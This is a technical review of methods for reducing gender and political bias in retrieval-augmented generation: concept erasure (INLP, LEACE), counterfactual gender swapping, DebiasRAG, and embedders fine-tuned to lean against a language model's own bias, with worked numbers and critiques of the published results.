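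If the representation z contains no information about gender, then a relevance score g(z) doesn't either, however complicated g is. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) rely on the same principle in *LEACE*, that a model's output can't contain more information about an attribute than its input does. But an attacker that predicts gender from z with 56% accuracy doesn't prove that the relevance score uses gender.

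In ranking, the first premise has to hold for each question separately, because a ranker compares only passages retrieved for the same question. Suppose a ranker favours passages about men for questions on governors and passages about women for questions on nurses. The two preferences could cancel out in the pooled data, and an attacker might find nothing. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) similarly point out that gender can be unreadable across a whole dataset of biographies but still readable among those of nurses.

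The second premise is true of AdvBert's relevance head, whose only input is z, but not of a whole RAG system. A keyword search may select the candidates before the ranker scores them, and the language model that writes the answer receives the passages themselves, pronouns included.

Even if both premises hold, equal distributions don't produce equal numbers in the top results. If 160 of 200 candidates are about men, a ranker whose scores are independent of gender will put an average of eight of them in the top ten.

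Independence doesn't ensure equal treatment of equally relevant passages either. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample to Elazar and Goldberg's claim, made in an appendix, that it does when the data are balanced. In a version adapted to search, half the passages are about men and half about women, and half of each group is relevant. A ranker gives a score of 1 to the relevant passages about men and the irrelevant ones about women, and 0 to the rest. Half of each group scores 1, so the score is independent of gender, yet every relevant passage about a woman ranks below every relevant passage about a man.

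### The cost when gender and relevance go together

Suppose a question has 100 candidate passages, 50 about men and 50 about women. Forty of the passages about men and ten of those about women are relevant. A perfect ranker puts the 50 relevant passages first.

If the scores have to be independent of gender, the top 50 must contain 25 passages from each group. At best, it will contain 25 relevant passages about men, the ten relevant ones about women and 15 irrelevant ones about women. The share of relevant passages then falls from 100% to 70%.

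A list of ten would lose no relevance, because it could hold five relevant passages from each group. Relevance starts to fall after position 20, when the relevant passages about women run out. If the question had only one relevant passage, relevance would suffer from the top of the list, since an irrelevant passage from the other group would have to score just as high.

Independence also creates a new inequality here. All ten relevant passages about women reach the top 50, but only 25 of the 40 about men do. He and colleagues prove that when the attribute and relevance are associated, a score that is independent of the attribute overall can't also be independent of it among equally relevant items, unless the score carries no information about relevance.

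The labels determine how much of the measured drop in relevance is a real loss. If annotators marked passages about men as relevant out of habit, part of the drop comes from removing their bias.

### Linear erasure

Other methods use linear algebra instead of an adversary. In iterative nullspace projection (INLP), Ravfogel and colleagues train a linear classifier, which predicts the attribute from a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector. They then remove the direction the classifier uses from each vector x, replacing x with x − (w·x)w, where w is that direction scaled to length 1. They repeat this with new classifiers until none does better than guessing.

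After 35 rounds of erasure on a set of word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-leaning from female-leaning words fell from 100% to 49.3%. A network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%, while a nonlinear support vector machine was at chance. Whether the erasure appeared to succeed therefore depended on which classifier was used to test it.

Retrieval depends on which vectors are near each other, and INLP changed this less. Ravfogel and colleagues counted how many of the 100 nearest neighbours of each profession had originally leaned male or female. INLP reduced the correlation between these counts and the professions' own original lean only from 0.852 to 0.734. These were vectors for single words, but an embedder treated with INLP might also keep many of its gendered neighbourhoods.

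Belrose and colleagues proved that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every group has the same average vector. Their method, LEACE, makes the averages equal in one step, with the smallest possible mean squared change to the vectors:

x′ = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

μ is the average of the vectors. W rescales the data so that its directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance, P picks out the part associated with the attribute, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling.

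On BERT vectors of short biographies, LEACE reduced linear gender prediction to chance, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when Belrose and colleagues retrained the profession classifier on the erased vectors, accuracy recovered to 78.1% and the gap widened to 0.158. LEACE makes the average vectors for men and women equal over all the biographies, but differences remain within each profession, and a retrained classifier can use them.

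The linear guarantee suits an embedder better than it suits a deep network, because many embedders score a passage by the dot product of its vector and the question's, a linear operation. For any fixed question, passages about men and women then have the same average score over the data used to fit LEACE. However, equal averages don't ensure a fair top ten. If half the passages about men score 0.9 and half score 0.1, while all those about women score 0.5, the averages match but passages about men take every top place. The averages may also differ among the candidate passages for a particular question. Many embedders also rescale vectors to length 1 before comparing them, and doing this after erasure breaks the guarantee because rescaling isn't linear.

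Linear erasure also reduces task accuracy more when the attribute and the task are associated. Ravfogel and colleagues varied the share of happy tweets written by Black authors. At 50%, INLP lowered sentiment accuracy from 76% to 75%. At 80%, INLP lowered accuracy from 84% to 67%, but it also reduced the gap between the two groups in how often the model classified sentiment correctly, from 0.45 to 0.15.

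He and colleagues found a similar loss of performance in chest X-rays. They applied LEACE to vectors meant for diagnosing collapsed lungs, to hide whether a patient had a chest tube, a common treatment for the condition. A linear model's probability of ranking a random X-ray with a collapsed lung above one without fell from 0.907 to 0.731, while a small neural network's fell only from 0.918 to 0.897. Much of the information about tubes also remained available to other models. Among patients with the same diagnosis, attackers could still rank those with a tube above those without 77% of the time, down from 87%. An embedder that compares vectors by dot product is exposed to the same kind of loss as the linear model.

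He and colleagues reduced the loss in performance by equalising the averages separately among patients with and without a collapsed lung. The linear model's score rose to 0.865, while the leak stayed about the same. Doing the same in search would mean equalising the averages separately among relevant and irrelevant passages, which requires relevance labels.

### Tests on modern text embeddings

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have erased gender, race or another demographic attribute from a modern embedder and then measured retrieval. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (Fan, Sachan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, applying LEACE to ten text embedders to remove information about a document's language or source. In one task, the embedder had to match German and Italian summaries of the same Swiss court case. E5-large ranked the right summary first 17.5% of the time before erasure and 82.6%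 after. On standard legal and news retrieval tests, erasure did not reduce average performance in the two embedders tested.

These results don't show that erasing gender would do as little harm. A summary's language is irrelevant to which case it describes, so erasing it only removes a distraction. For the standard tests, Fan and colleagues used erasers fitted to other collections, which removed differences that mattered little in those tests. They also warn that erasure may affect short questions differently from whole documents, and note that earlier work on multilingual search had mixed results. A later section covers a similar attempt to remove the direction that marks machine-written text.

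Work on demographic attributes has mostly tested classification. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) erases attributes from the representations of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, but tests them on predicting how helpful an answer is. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) go beyond linear erasure. They train an encoder to produce a representation independent of the attribute, and a decoder to rebuild the original vector from that representation and the attribute's label. If both worked perfectly, only the attribute would be missing from the representation. Their proof assumes that everything else in the text is independent of the attribute, which is false when gender and relevance are correlated. They also note that training isn't guaranteed to achieve perfect independence and reconstruction.

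Chen and colleagues worked with embedders made for retrieval, but they steered gender instead of erasing it. They took the average difference between the internal values for male and female versions of a passage and added multiples of it while the model ran. Adding it at the late attention heads moved scores towards whichever gender they chose. Adding it to the input word vectors in either direction shrank the gap between the versions, which may mean that it only acted as noise. They did not determine how either change affects the ranking of relevant passages.

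## Swapping gendered words, in training text and in retrieved passages

Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) changes the text a model learns from rather than the model's internal representation. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018) named the method in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*. Another team published nearly the same idea in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (2018). More than 80% of the people with a gendered pronoun in its training texts were male, so the team added a copy of the texts with the genders swapped.

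Both teams worked on pronouns rather than search. In 2026, a system called DebiasRAG applied the swap to retrieved passages. Many of the swapped copies are false, which matters more in retrieval than in training.

### The swap as a function on text

Lu and colleagues start from a way of measuring bias. They give a model two texts that differ only in gender and compare its scores. The first text is x and the second is c(x), where c is an intervention, a function that takes a text and returns the changed copy. The two texts form a matched pair. The bias of a scoring function s is the average difference over a set of such pairs:

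bias = average of (s(x) − s(c(x)))

One pair is "The doctor ran because he was late" and "The doctor ran because she was late". A coreference model, which identifies words that refer to the same person, scores the link between "doctor" and the pronoun in each sentence. The difference is the "he" score minus the "she" score. Lu and colleagues average the absolute values of these differences across many occupations, so that positive and negative differences don't cancel out.

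The same function then produces the extra training data. If the training set D consists of texts x with correct outputs y, the augmented set is:

D ∪ {(c(x), y) for every (x, y) in D}

Every copy keeps the original's correct output. In the example, the pronoun refers to the doctor in both versions. A passage that explains parallel parking also stays relevant when its driver becomes a woman. But a passage changed to describe a queen no longer answers a question about a particular king.

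The simplest intervention swaps each word in a list of 124 pairs, such as "actor" and "actress", for its partner. A second version also uses part-of-speech labels to decide whether "her" should become "him", as in "I saw her", or "his", as in "her car". It skips any gendered word that refers to someone with a proper name, so that Queen Elizabeth doesn't become King Elizabeth.

### Results on pronouns and occupations

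Lu and colleagues trained two coreference models on 2,408 documents, and a small language model on Wikipedia text. They measured bias by putting about 60 occupations into template sentences like the one about the doctor.

| Model | Training data | Bias | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coreference model | Original | 3.00 | F1 67.2 |
| First coreference model | CDA with grammar rules | 1.03 | F1 67.4 |
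| Second coreference model | Original | 2.95 | F1 69.1 |
| Second coreference model | CDA with grammar rules | 0.93 | F1 69.0 |
| Language model | Original | 0.054 | Perplexity 83.4 |
| Language model | CDA with grammar rules | 0.029 | Perplexity 84.0 |
| Language model | CDA, every listed word | 0.008 | Perplexity 83.6 |

F1 combines precision and recall, and higher is better. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts new text, so lower is better. The bias figures for the two kinds of model are on different scales.

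In the coreference models, CDA removed about two thirds of the measured bias with almost no loss in performance. In the language model, surprisingly, the crude swap removed 85% of the bias and the grammatical one only 46%. This is probably because the grammatical swap doesn't change pronouns that refer to named people, and Wikipedia mentions many such people.

Lu and colleagues also tracked bias during training. It grew as models trained on the original data got better at their task, but it grew much less when the training data included the swapped copies.

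The tests favour the method because they swap "he" and "she" just as the training data does. A model can pass them and still connect nurses with tenderness and surgeons with authority. Still, the basic result seems to hold for newer models. *Rewriting History* (2025) swapped the pronouns in pretraining documents that mention stereotyped professions, and the accuracy gap between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences shrank in both model sizes tested.

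### How named people distort the balance

Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019), in *It's All in the Name*, point out that skipping named people can strengthen a bias. Suppose a corpus has 100 sentences about surgeons, 90 with "he" and 10 with "she". Swapping the gendered words in every sentence and adding the copies gives 100 of each. But if all the men have names and none of the women do, the grammatical version copies the 90 sentences about men unchanged and turns the 10 about women into sentences about men. The augmented corpus then has 190 sentences with "he" and 10 with "she", which raises the male share from 90% to 95%. Real text is rarely so lopsided. If only 60 of the men had names, the male share would fall to 80%, still far from half.

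Their solution is to swap the names too. They took the 2,500 most common names for each sex from US Social Security records and paired names that are similarly common and similarly specific to one sex. If John were paired with Taylor, which both sexes use, the swap would often fail to change the gender. Pairing James with the much rarer Sybil would make Sybil a new marker of male contexts, since the name would hardly ever appear anywhere else.

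Counterfactual data substitution also avoids duplicating the corpus. It replaces each document with its swapped version with a probability of 50%, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Duplicating the corpus would double the training time and make most words occur an even number of times, which never happens in natural text.

### Words that still cluster by gender

A word can carry a gender association without appearing near "he" or "she". *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed how much of this indirect bias survives two methods of debiasing word vectors. It did not test CDA. Projection removes the part of each neutral word's vector that points along the difference between "he" and "she". GN-GloVe trains new vectors with most of the gender information in a single number, which users can then drop.

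Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 words that leaned most towards men in the original vectors and the 500 that leaned most towards women, and used an algorithm to sort their debiased vectors into two clusters without using gender labels. The clusters matched the original leanings for 92.5% of the words after projection and 85.6% with GN-GloVe. A classifier trained on the debiased vectors of 1,000 words predicted the original leaning of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy after projection and 96.5% with GN-GloVe, compared with 98.3% and 98.7% on the corresponding ordinary vectors.

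Debiasing moves "nurse" away from "she" but leaves it close to "receptionist" and "caregiver", which have moved in the same way. An embedder with the same fault could retrieve a stereotyped set of passages for a question that contains no gendered words.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues ran similar tests on vectors they had trained on swapped news text and swapped Wikipedia articles. Ordinary CDA didn't remove the clusters either. When they swapped names and substituted documents, a measure of how cleanly the clusters separate by gender fell by 58% on the news text and 39% on Wikipedia. The classifier could still recover the original gender leaning of 88.9% of the Wikipedia words. They note that some of the remaining clustering may be harmless, because "engineer" and "car" are related for reasons that have little to do with men.

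Projection did slightly better than swapping on direct bias, but it also damaged ordinary information about gender. In a test with analogies such as "boy is to girl as nephew is to niece", projection raised the error rate on the news vectors from 9.3% to at least 27.1%, while swapping lowered it. Swapping turns a sentence about a nephew into a consistent sentence about a niece, so the vectors can still capture which words go together.

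### Longer copies from a language model

Swapping can also make a language model less fluent. Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, attribute this to swapped copies that differ from the model's pretraining text. Their method, Context-CDA, applies an ordinary swap to sentences from news commentary, then uses Llama 3 8B to rewrite each swapped sentence with more context.

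The models to be debiased are much smaller and may not handle the result well, so Parihar and colleagues filter it by semantic entropy. For each sentence, they sample several rewordings, group those that imply one another, and measure how widely the probability spreads over the groups. High entropy means the small model's interpretation of the sentence is uncertain. They discard the 30% of sentences with the highest entropy and train on the rest.

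They measured bias with the gender questions from two benchmarks. In StereoSet, the model chooses between a stereotyped completion of a sentence, a completion that contradicts the stereotype, and an unrelated one. The stereotype score is the percentage of cases in which it prefers the stereotype to its opposite, so 50 is ideal. The language score is the percentage in which it prefers a meaningful completion to an unrelated one. A combined score, ICAT, has a maximum of 100:

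ICAT = language score × min(stereotype score, 100 − stereotype score) / 50

CrowS-Pairs consists of pairs of sentences in which one sentence is more stereotyped than the other. Its score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped sentence, and again 50 is ideal.

| Model | Training | Stereotype score | Language score | ICAT | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
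| BERT | None | 59.95 | 79.87 | 63.96 | 58.01 |
| BERT | CDA | 58.55 | 68.41 | 56.71 | 54.96 |
| BERT | Context-CDA | 57.75 | 78.67 | 66.48 | 53.43 |
| GPT-2 | None | 63.17 | 77.46 | 57.04 | 51.52 |
| GPT-2 | CDA | 57.34 | 69.61 | 59.39 | 50.01 |
| GPT-2 | Context-CDA | 56.13 | 75.25 | 66.01 | 50.76 |

The longer copies restore most of the fluency lost to ordinary swapping. Their effect on bias is modest, since BERT still scores the stereotype higher about 58% of the time. Parihar and colleagues write that Context-CDA outperforms ordinary CDA on all of these bias measures, but GPT-2 did marginally better on CrowS-Pairs with ordinary CDA. They also chose the 30% cut-off by comparing it with 20% and 40% on these same benchmarks, which probably makes the results look slightly better than they are. When they further trained the models for practical tasks, such as recognising occupations from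 biographies, the bias was mostly about the same as after ordinary CDA.

The largest model Parihar and colleagues debiased has a billion parameters, so the method has not been tested on models comparable to the leading ones of 2026. Because Llama adds its own context, the copies also contain details that nobody has checked. They suggest fact-checking as a future improvement.

### DebiasRAG: swapping at query time

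Chu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Debias RAG*, use swapped text without training the language model at all. Their system puts it in the prompt, in five steps:

1. Before anyone asks a question, the developer stores a collection of biased texts, called the avoid set. Chu and colleagues generated theirs with BERT, from prompts that bring out differences between groups.
2. When a question q arrives, the system retrieves the biased texts nearest to it.
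3. It replaces each listed word in those texts with its partner, rewrites the result for fluency and keeps the most fluent version.
4. It retrieves ordinary passages from the corpus, if there is one, and pools them with the swapped texts.
5. It discards candidates that are too similar to the retrieved biased texts, scores the others and gives the best few to the language model.

The score of a candidate c is a weighted sum:

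S(c) = θ₁ × relevance(c) + θ₂ × distance(c), where θ₁ + θ₂ = 1

Relevance is the similarity between the candidate's vector and the question's. Distance is 1 minus the candidate's similarity to the nearest retrieved biased text. The system rescales both to run from 0 to 1 across the pool before adding them.

The two halves of this design seem to work against each other. A swapped copy shares nearly all its words with the biased text it came from, so its vector will usually be close to that text's, and the distance term will mark it down. Suppose the pool contains a swapped copy, an ordinary passage on the subject and an irrelevant one:

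| Candidate | Relevance, raw and rescaled | Distance, raw and rescaled | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped copy | 0.80, 1.0 | 0.05, 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Ordinary passage | 0.70, 0.8 | 0.50, 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Irrelevant passage | 0.30, 0.0 | 0.80, 1.0 | 0.5 |

The swapped copy only ties with the irrelevant passage, and step 5 might already have discarded it. The rewriting in step 3 may move some copies further away. Chu and colleagues don't report how many copies reach the prompt, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect comes from swapping.

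In the formal description, the system adjusts the weights θ after each question towards a target that adds relevance and distance in equal parts and includes no measure of bias. In the experiments, however, Chu and colleagues describe tuning the weights on questions from StereoSet to improve the scores.

### DebiasRAG on the benchmarks

Each cell gives the score without DebiasRAG and then with it. The StereoSet figures are for the questions about gender.

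| Model | Stereotype score | Language score | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 54.8, 51.4 | 98.8, 93.0 | 41.1, 41.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 57.7, 53.9 | 99.6, 92.2 | 40.1, 41.7 |
| BERT | 59.7, 55.6 | 86.3, 86.0 | 55.7, 54.4 |

The stereotype score moved three or four points towards 50 in every model. Ordinary retrieval from a small collection of Wikipedia text had moved Llama 3's score away from 50, to 58.9. Across all StereoSet categories, GPT-2's score fell from 57.6 to 49.7. That is close to the ideal of 50, but a model could also average 50 by always choosing the stereotype for one group and never for another.

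Results on CrowS-Pairs hardly changed. Chu and colleagues used StereoSet to build the system as well as to test it. They tuned the weights on its questions and name it as a source of questions for generating the avoid set, and they don't describe keeping those questions out of the test. You would expect a large gain on StereoSet and a small one on CrowS-Pairs if part of the StereoSet gain came from fitting the benchmark.

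Bias in BB3-175B, a much larger chatbot model, fell on three of five tests but rose on the other two, from 29.7% to 33.9% and from 79.2% to 96.7%. A simple written prompt did about as well on the first three and lowered bias on the other two, to 19.5% and 72.1%. A written instruction had also worked better than filtering the corpus in Hu and colleagues' experiments with toxic dialogues.

It is also hard to rank DebiasRAG against other methods. A chart comparing it with two of them is labeled Llama 3, but shows the scores that Chu and colleagues give elsewhere for GPT-2 on all of StereoSet's categories. For one of these two methods, the chart shows a language score of 87.43 and a stereotype score of 56.05. Parihar and colleagues list the same numbers for GPT-2 on gender questions alone, and under a different method's name. Even for GPT-2 without debiasing, the two papers give different stereotype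 scores on gender, 54.8 and 63.2.

Some sample outputs raise doubts about the aim itself. Given the sentence "My mother came into the house", Llama 3 wrote that she started cooking and cleaning, while with DebiasRAG it wrote that she started drinking beer and playing pool. In another example, the continuation about a schoolboy changed from looking after his baby sister to being "very studious", which is hard to count as a reduction in bias.

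Chu and colleagues wanted to debias the language model, and they used retrieval because it takes fewer resources than retraining. Even so, Llama 3 took at least twice as long to answer. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs suit the aim of debiasing a model because they measure which sentences it prefers. They don't measure slant in answers drawn from real documents, or whether the answers became less accurate.

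### One passage through the swap

Suppose a magazine article about women drivers contains this passage:

*In 1888 Bertha Benz took her husband's car without telling him, and on the way she cleared its fuel line with her hatpin. Today some women stop driving at night during the menopause, and ministers have done nothing to help them.*

The first sentence is true. Benz was making the first long journey by car, about 100 kilometres, in a vehicle that her husband Carl had invented. Swapping every word on the list gives:

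*In 1888 Bertha Benz took his wife's car without telling her, and on the way he cleared its fuel line with his hatpin. Today some men stop driving at night during the menopause, and ministers have done nothing to help them.*

A swap that gives men menopause is the easiest kind of error to spot. Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2024) warn of the same error in *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI*, and an earlier review, *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2019), gives the example "he gave birth". Developers can exclude sex-linked subjects from swapping. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit that changes the patient's gender in emergency cases, left 22 cases about pregnancy and other sex-linked conditions unswapped.

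In training data, errors like this could teach a model that menopause has nothing to do with women, and the usual benchmarks might not show it. *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 7B use largely the same internal components to connect "nurse" with "she", a stereotype, and "sister" with "she", a fact. Switching off the neurons most responsible for the stereotypes sharply reduced the models' accuracy on the facts, while some bias scores appeared to improve. The study didn't test swapped training data. The nephew and niece analogies suggest that swapping does less damage to words with a partner on the list, but "menopause" has none.

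The false history is harder to fix, and more thorough swapping makes it harder to notice. Lu and colleagues' grammar rules leave words that refer to Bertha Benz unchanged because she is named, but they change "husband" to "wife" because this passage doesn't name him. Bertha therefore "took her wife's car". If the program swaps names as well, she becomes, say, Albert Benz, who took his wife's car and cleared its fuel line. That sentence reads normally, and nothing in it suggests that Albert never existed.

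The hatpin has no partner on the list, so it stays in the swapped copy, and a model can still use it to guess that the driver was a woman. The program Draelos (2026) uses in *Matriarchy Classics* to swap the genders in whole novels needs a list of more than 930 entries, and she still corrected about 40 of the 3,407 sentences in *The Great Gatsby* by hand. "Perfume" had to become "cologne". A man with shaving lather on his cheekbone became a woman with lather on her ankle, a change that a list of gendered words would miss because "cheekbone" isn't one.

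A language model can catch some of these cues, but it also makes new errors. When Draelos asked ChatGPT in July 2026 to swap only the gendered words in the novel's opening, it changed the sex of the narrator's dog but not that of the Finnish woman who cooked his breakfast.

Some sentences are biased regardless of the gender of the person they describe. *CORGI-PM* (2023), a collection of Chinese sentences with gender bias, includes one whose speaker is sometimes "naughty like a boy". Swapping the gendered word would give "naughty like a girl", which generalises just as much about a sex. The human editors deleted the comparison instead.

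The swap leaves the passage's last clause, about ministers, unchanged because no word list covers its political slant. Changing the party in power, as researchers do in paired political prompts, would only shift the blame to different ministers.

### False passages in training and in prompts

Albert Benz does little harm in the training data of a ranker, which produces only scores. Nobody reads the copy.

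A language model is more exposed to false training text because it can repeat what it learned. With ordinary CDA, it also trains on the original documents. With substitution, half the documents appear only in their false versions. That hardly mattered to Hall Maudslay and colleagues, who were training word vectors, but substitution would be a poor way to teach a language model historical facts.

In a prompt, the copy may be one of only five passages that the language model is instructed to base its answer on. If someone asks who made the first long car journey, the model could answer "Albert Benz" and cite the magazine. A model that follows its sources closely is more likely to make this mistake than one that relies on its memory.

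DebiasRAG probably produced few false facts of this kind in the experiments. Its avoid set came from prompts designed to expose stereotypes, and swapping the gendered words in a sentence about an unnamed mother doesn't make a false claim about a real person. But the design lets a developer replace the avoid set at any time. If the new set contained real biased articles, the system would write false versions of real events while answering a query, and it would check the wording only for fluency.

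The distance term could also push out true passages, because a passage can resemble a biased text without being biased. If a biased article about older drivers quotes a correct crash statistic, the official report with that statistic will resemble the article and lose points for it.

Draelos suggests gender-swapping history textbooks to explore an alternative past. Her readers would know the text had been changed, but a language model would need a label on each invented passage and an instruction not to cite it. Neither Chu and colleagues nor Parihar and colleagues tested whether models avoid citing passages labelled this way.

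A developer can avoid the problem by searching for a real passage about the other group. For the question about early motoring, the developer might include a passage about Carl Benz alongside the one about Bertha. This works only if the corpus contains such a passage.

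## An embedder trained to lean the other way

Using a real passage about the other group avoids the invented history that swapping produces, but an ordinary embedder may not rank that passage first. Kim and colleagues trained embedders to rank such passages higher. They asked a system built on the language model Llama 3.1 405B a question with more than one defensible answer: "Who is known for leading a movement for civil rights and social justice?" With the ordinary embedder, the system retrieved a real document about Martin Luther King Jr. and answered with his name. With a retrained embedder, it retrieved a real document about Rosa Parks and answered with hers.

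Neutral retrieval can still lead to biased answers, because the language model has a bias of its own. The main finding is that the embedder usually had to lean the opposite way to balance the answers. AdvBert, by contrast, aimed only for neutral rankings.

### Training on opposed documents

Kim and colleagues used GTE-base, an embedder with 109 million parameters, and retrieved one document per question. They had GPT-4o write two sets of questions. The gender set has 172 training and 145 test questions that either a man's or a woman's name could answer, such as "Who is a famous athlete known for breaking multiple records?" The political set has 600 training and 200 test questions. Each question gives a liberal and a conservative statement on a subject such as the minimum wage, and the model picks one.

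For each training question, they ran three searches across several public collections, using the plain question, the question with an instruction to answer with a female name, and the question with an instruction to answer with a male name. For politics, the instructions asked for a liberal or a conservative perspective. GPT-4o-mini then classified each document by gender or political view. Documents about women or with conservative views served as positive examples, and those about men or with liberal views served as negative ones.

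Contrastive training moves a question's vector towards the positive documents and away from the negative ones. The loss for one question is:

loss = −log(P / (P + N))

P is the sum of exp(cos(q, d)/τ) over the positive documents, and N is the same sum over the negative ones. cos(q, d) is the similarity between the question and document vectors, and τ sets how much small differences matter. Kim and colleagues give τ as 50, but dividing by 50 would make realistic differences almost disappear, so they probably multiplied by 50. Suppose a positive document about a woman has a similarity of 0.78 to the question, and a negative one about a man has 0.80. Multiplying by 50 turns the gap of 0.02 into 1, and the loss is 1.31. If training reverses the gap, the loss falls to 0.31.

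These are real documents, not counterfactuals, so those about King and Parks also differ in their dates, events and wording. The embedder may learn some of these incidental differences along with gender. The method doesn't need an adversary, because it uses standard contrastive training and Kim and colleagues only changed which documents count as positive.

Heavy retraining can damage an embedder's general ability to search, so they also tried two gentler methods. Partial fine-tuning changes only the last one to four layers. Weight merging trains the whole embedder and then averages each of its parameters θ with the original value:

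θ (merged) = (1 − λ) × θ (original) + λ × θ (trained)

They used five values of λ from 0.1 to 0.9. There were ten versions of the embedder, of which four were partial, five merged and one fully trained. Using two learning rates and three training lengths for each version made 60 embedders per task, or 120 in all. Each took less than two hours to train on a single graphics processor.

They chose 20 embedders with evenly spread biases from each set of 60. They connected these to six language models: Llama 3.1 (8, 70 and 405 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (9 and 27 billion) and Mistral 7B.

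### From the embedder's bias to the answer's

The bias score runs from −1 to 1. For gender, it is the number of texts about women minus the number about men, divided by the number of questions. A text that mentions both or neither counts as 0. If every text is about either a man or a woman, a score of −0.5 means that 75% of the texts are about men. For politics, −1 means entirely liberal and 1 means entirely conservative.

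Kim and colleagues apply this score to the retrieved documents (embedder bias, E), to the model's answers without documents (model bias, L) and to its answers with documents (answer bias, R). They relate the three as follows:

R = s × E + L + ε

The sensitivity, s, is the share of a change in embedder bias that reaches the answers. At s = 1, all of it does, and at s = 0, none. The noise term, ε, covers everything else, such as irrelevant documents. Setting R to zero gives the embedder bias that balances the answers:

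E* = −(L + ε) / s

If the model leans liberal even with neutral retrieval, L + ε is negative and E* is positive, so the embedder has to lean conservative. E can't exceed 1, so the correction works only if s is at least as large as the lean it has to cancel. Kim and colleagues found that Qwen 2 7B fails this condition. It leaned strongly liberal and responded so little to the documents that no embedder could balance its political answers.

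For the six main models, the answer bias rose roughly in a straight line with the embedder bias, so two published points per model are enough to estimate the slope, or sensitivity. For Llama 405B, the political answer bias was −0.47 with the ordinary embedder, whose own bias was −0.43, and zero at an embedder bias of 0.04. The estimated sensitivity is 0.47 / (0.04 + 0.43) = 1.00. The same calculation for Llama 8B gives 0.50 / (0.40 + 0.43) = 0.60. The last two columns of the table contain estimates of this kind, which are rough because the ordinary embedder may not lie exactly on the line fitted to the retrained ones.

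| Model, political questions | Model bias | Answer bias, ordinary embedder | Embedder bias for balanced answers | Sensitivity (estimate) | Answer bias with neutral retrieval (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | −0.85 | −0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.24 |
| Llama 70B | −0.89 | −0.50 | 0.11 | 0.93 | −0.10 |
| Llama 405B | −0.81 | −0.47 | 0.04 | 1.00 | −0.04 |
| Gemma 9B | −0.14 | −0.25 | 0.43 | 0.29 | −0.13 |
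| Gemma 27B | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.22 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.81 | −0.52 | 0.53 | 0.54 | −0.29 |

Llama 8B and Llama 405B have almost the same bias without documents, but they need very different embedders to offset it. A neutral embedder would nearly balance the larger model's answers but leave the smaller model's answers clearly liberal. Kim and colleagues suggest that larger models follow instructions better, including the instruction to use the document. If so, the leading models of 2026 may need little opposing bias in the embedder on similar tasks, but the experiment covers only models from 2024.

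The noise term ε is surprisingly large. Llama 405B's bias is −0.81 without documents and about −0.04 with neutral retrieval, so ε must be about 0.77. A developer who ignored ε would calculate an ideal embedder bias of 0.81 instead of 0.04, and the answers would be strongly conservative, at about 0.77. The model's bias without documents is therefore a poor guide to how biased the embedder should be.

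Part of this shift probably comes from the prompts. The models were told to choose the best answer, but when they were given a document, they were told to choose the best answer *based on the context*. In one test, the retrained embedder found a Republican text on energy policy, and Llama 8B switched from the statement in favour of government investment to the one in favour of free markets, while Gemma 9B did not switch. Llama's switch may show good reading comprehension more than a change of political lean. The models' sensitivity to retrieved text could be quite different when they answer an open question in several paragraphs.

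### Gender needed a larger reversal

Without documents, all six models named mostly men on the gender questions, scoring from −0.51 to −0.67. The ordinary embedder was less biased, at −0.25, but answers given with its documents still scored between −0.51 and −0.66. Balanced answers required an embedder bias of 0.32 to 0.38, or about two documents about women for every one about a man.

The same two-point calculation gives sensitivities between about 0.8 and 1.1. With neutral retrieval, the answers would still score between −0.30 and −0.40, so men would make up 65% to 70% of the people named. Even Llama 405B, which needed almost no reversal for politics, needed an embedder bias of 0.32 here.

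Kim and colleagues attribute the high sensitivity to gaps in the models' training. Developers have trained models not to assume that a doctor is a man, but apparently not to vary which famous people they name. Another possible reason is that these questions have many right answers and the document supplies one of them. Parihar and Cheng similarly suggest, based on correlations in Llama 3 8B's responses, that retrieving more text about women may counteract the model's male-skewed stereotypes. They didn't test this by changing the retrieved text.

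Across both tasks, the best embedder leaned the other way in 11 of 12 cases, although two of the political reversals were small. The exception was Gemma 27B, whose political answers were almost balanced from the start.

The linear relation can't hold over the whole range, because the estimates for Llama 405B would predict a gender score of about −1.5 if every document were about a man, and the lowest possible score is −1. The relation is useful for adjusting an embedder within the range tested.

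### The cost in retrieval quality

To measure utility, Kim and colleagues ran the embedders on seven standard search collections, on subjects including medicine, science and finance, and scored only the top result, using nDCG. The ordinary embedder scored 0.526. The embedders that balanced the gender answers scored between 0.519 and 0.528, so the reversal had almost no effect on utility.

The political embedders scored between 0.481 and 0.526. Scores generally fell most for those with the largest reversals, and the score of the one for Llama 8B fell by about 9%. These collections test general search, so they don't show whether a document retrieved for a gender or political question was as useful as the one it replaced.

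Fine-tuning did much better than a projection method. Kim and colleagues took the part of the question's vector that points along the vector for the word "female" or "republican" and multiplied it by a number α. Setting α to 0 removes that part, much as linear erasure does, while values above 1 enlarge it. The projection method could also balance the answers, but the score on the search collections fell to between 0.38 and 0.42 for gender and between 0.37 and 0.51 for politics.

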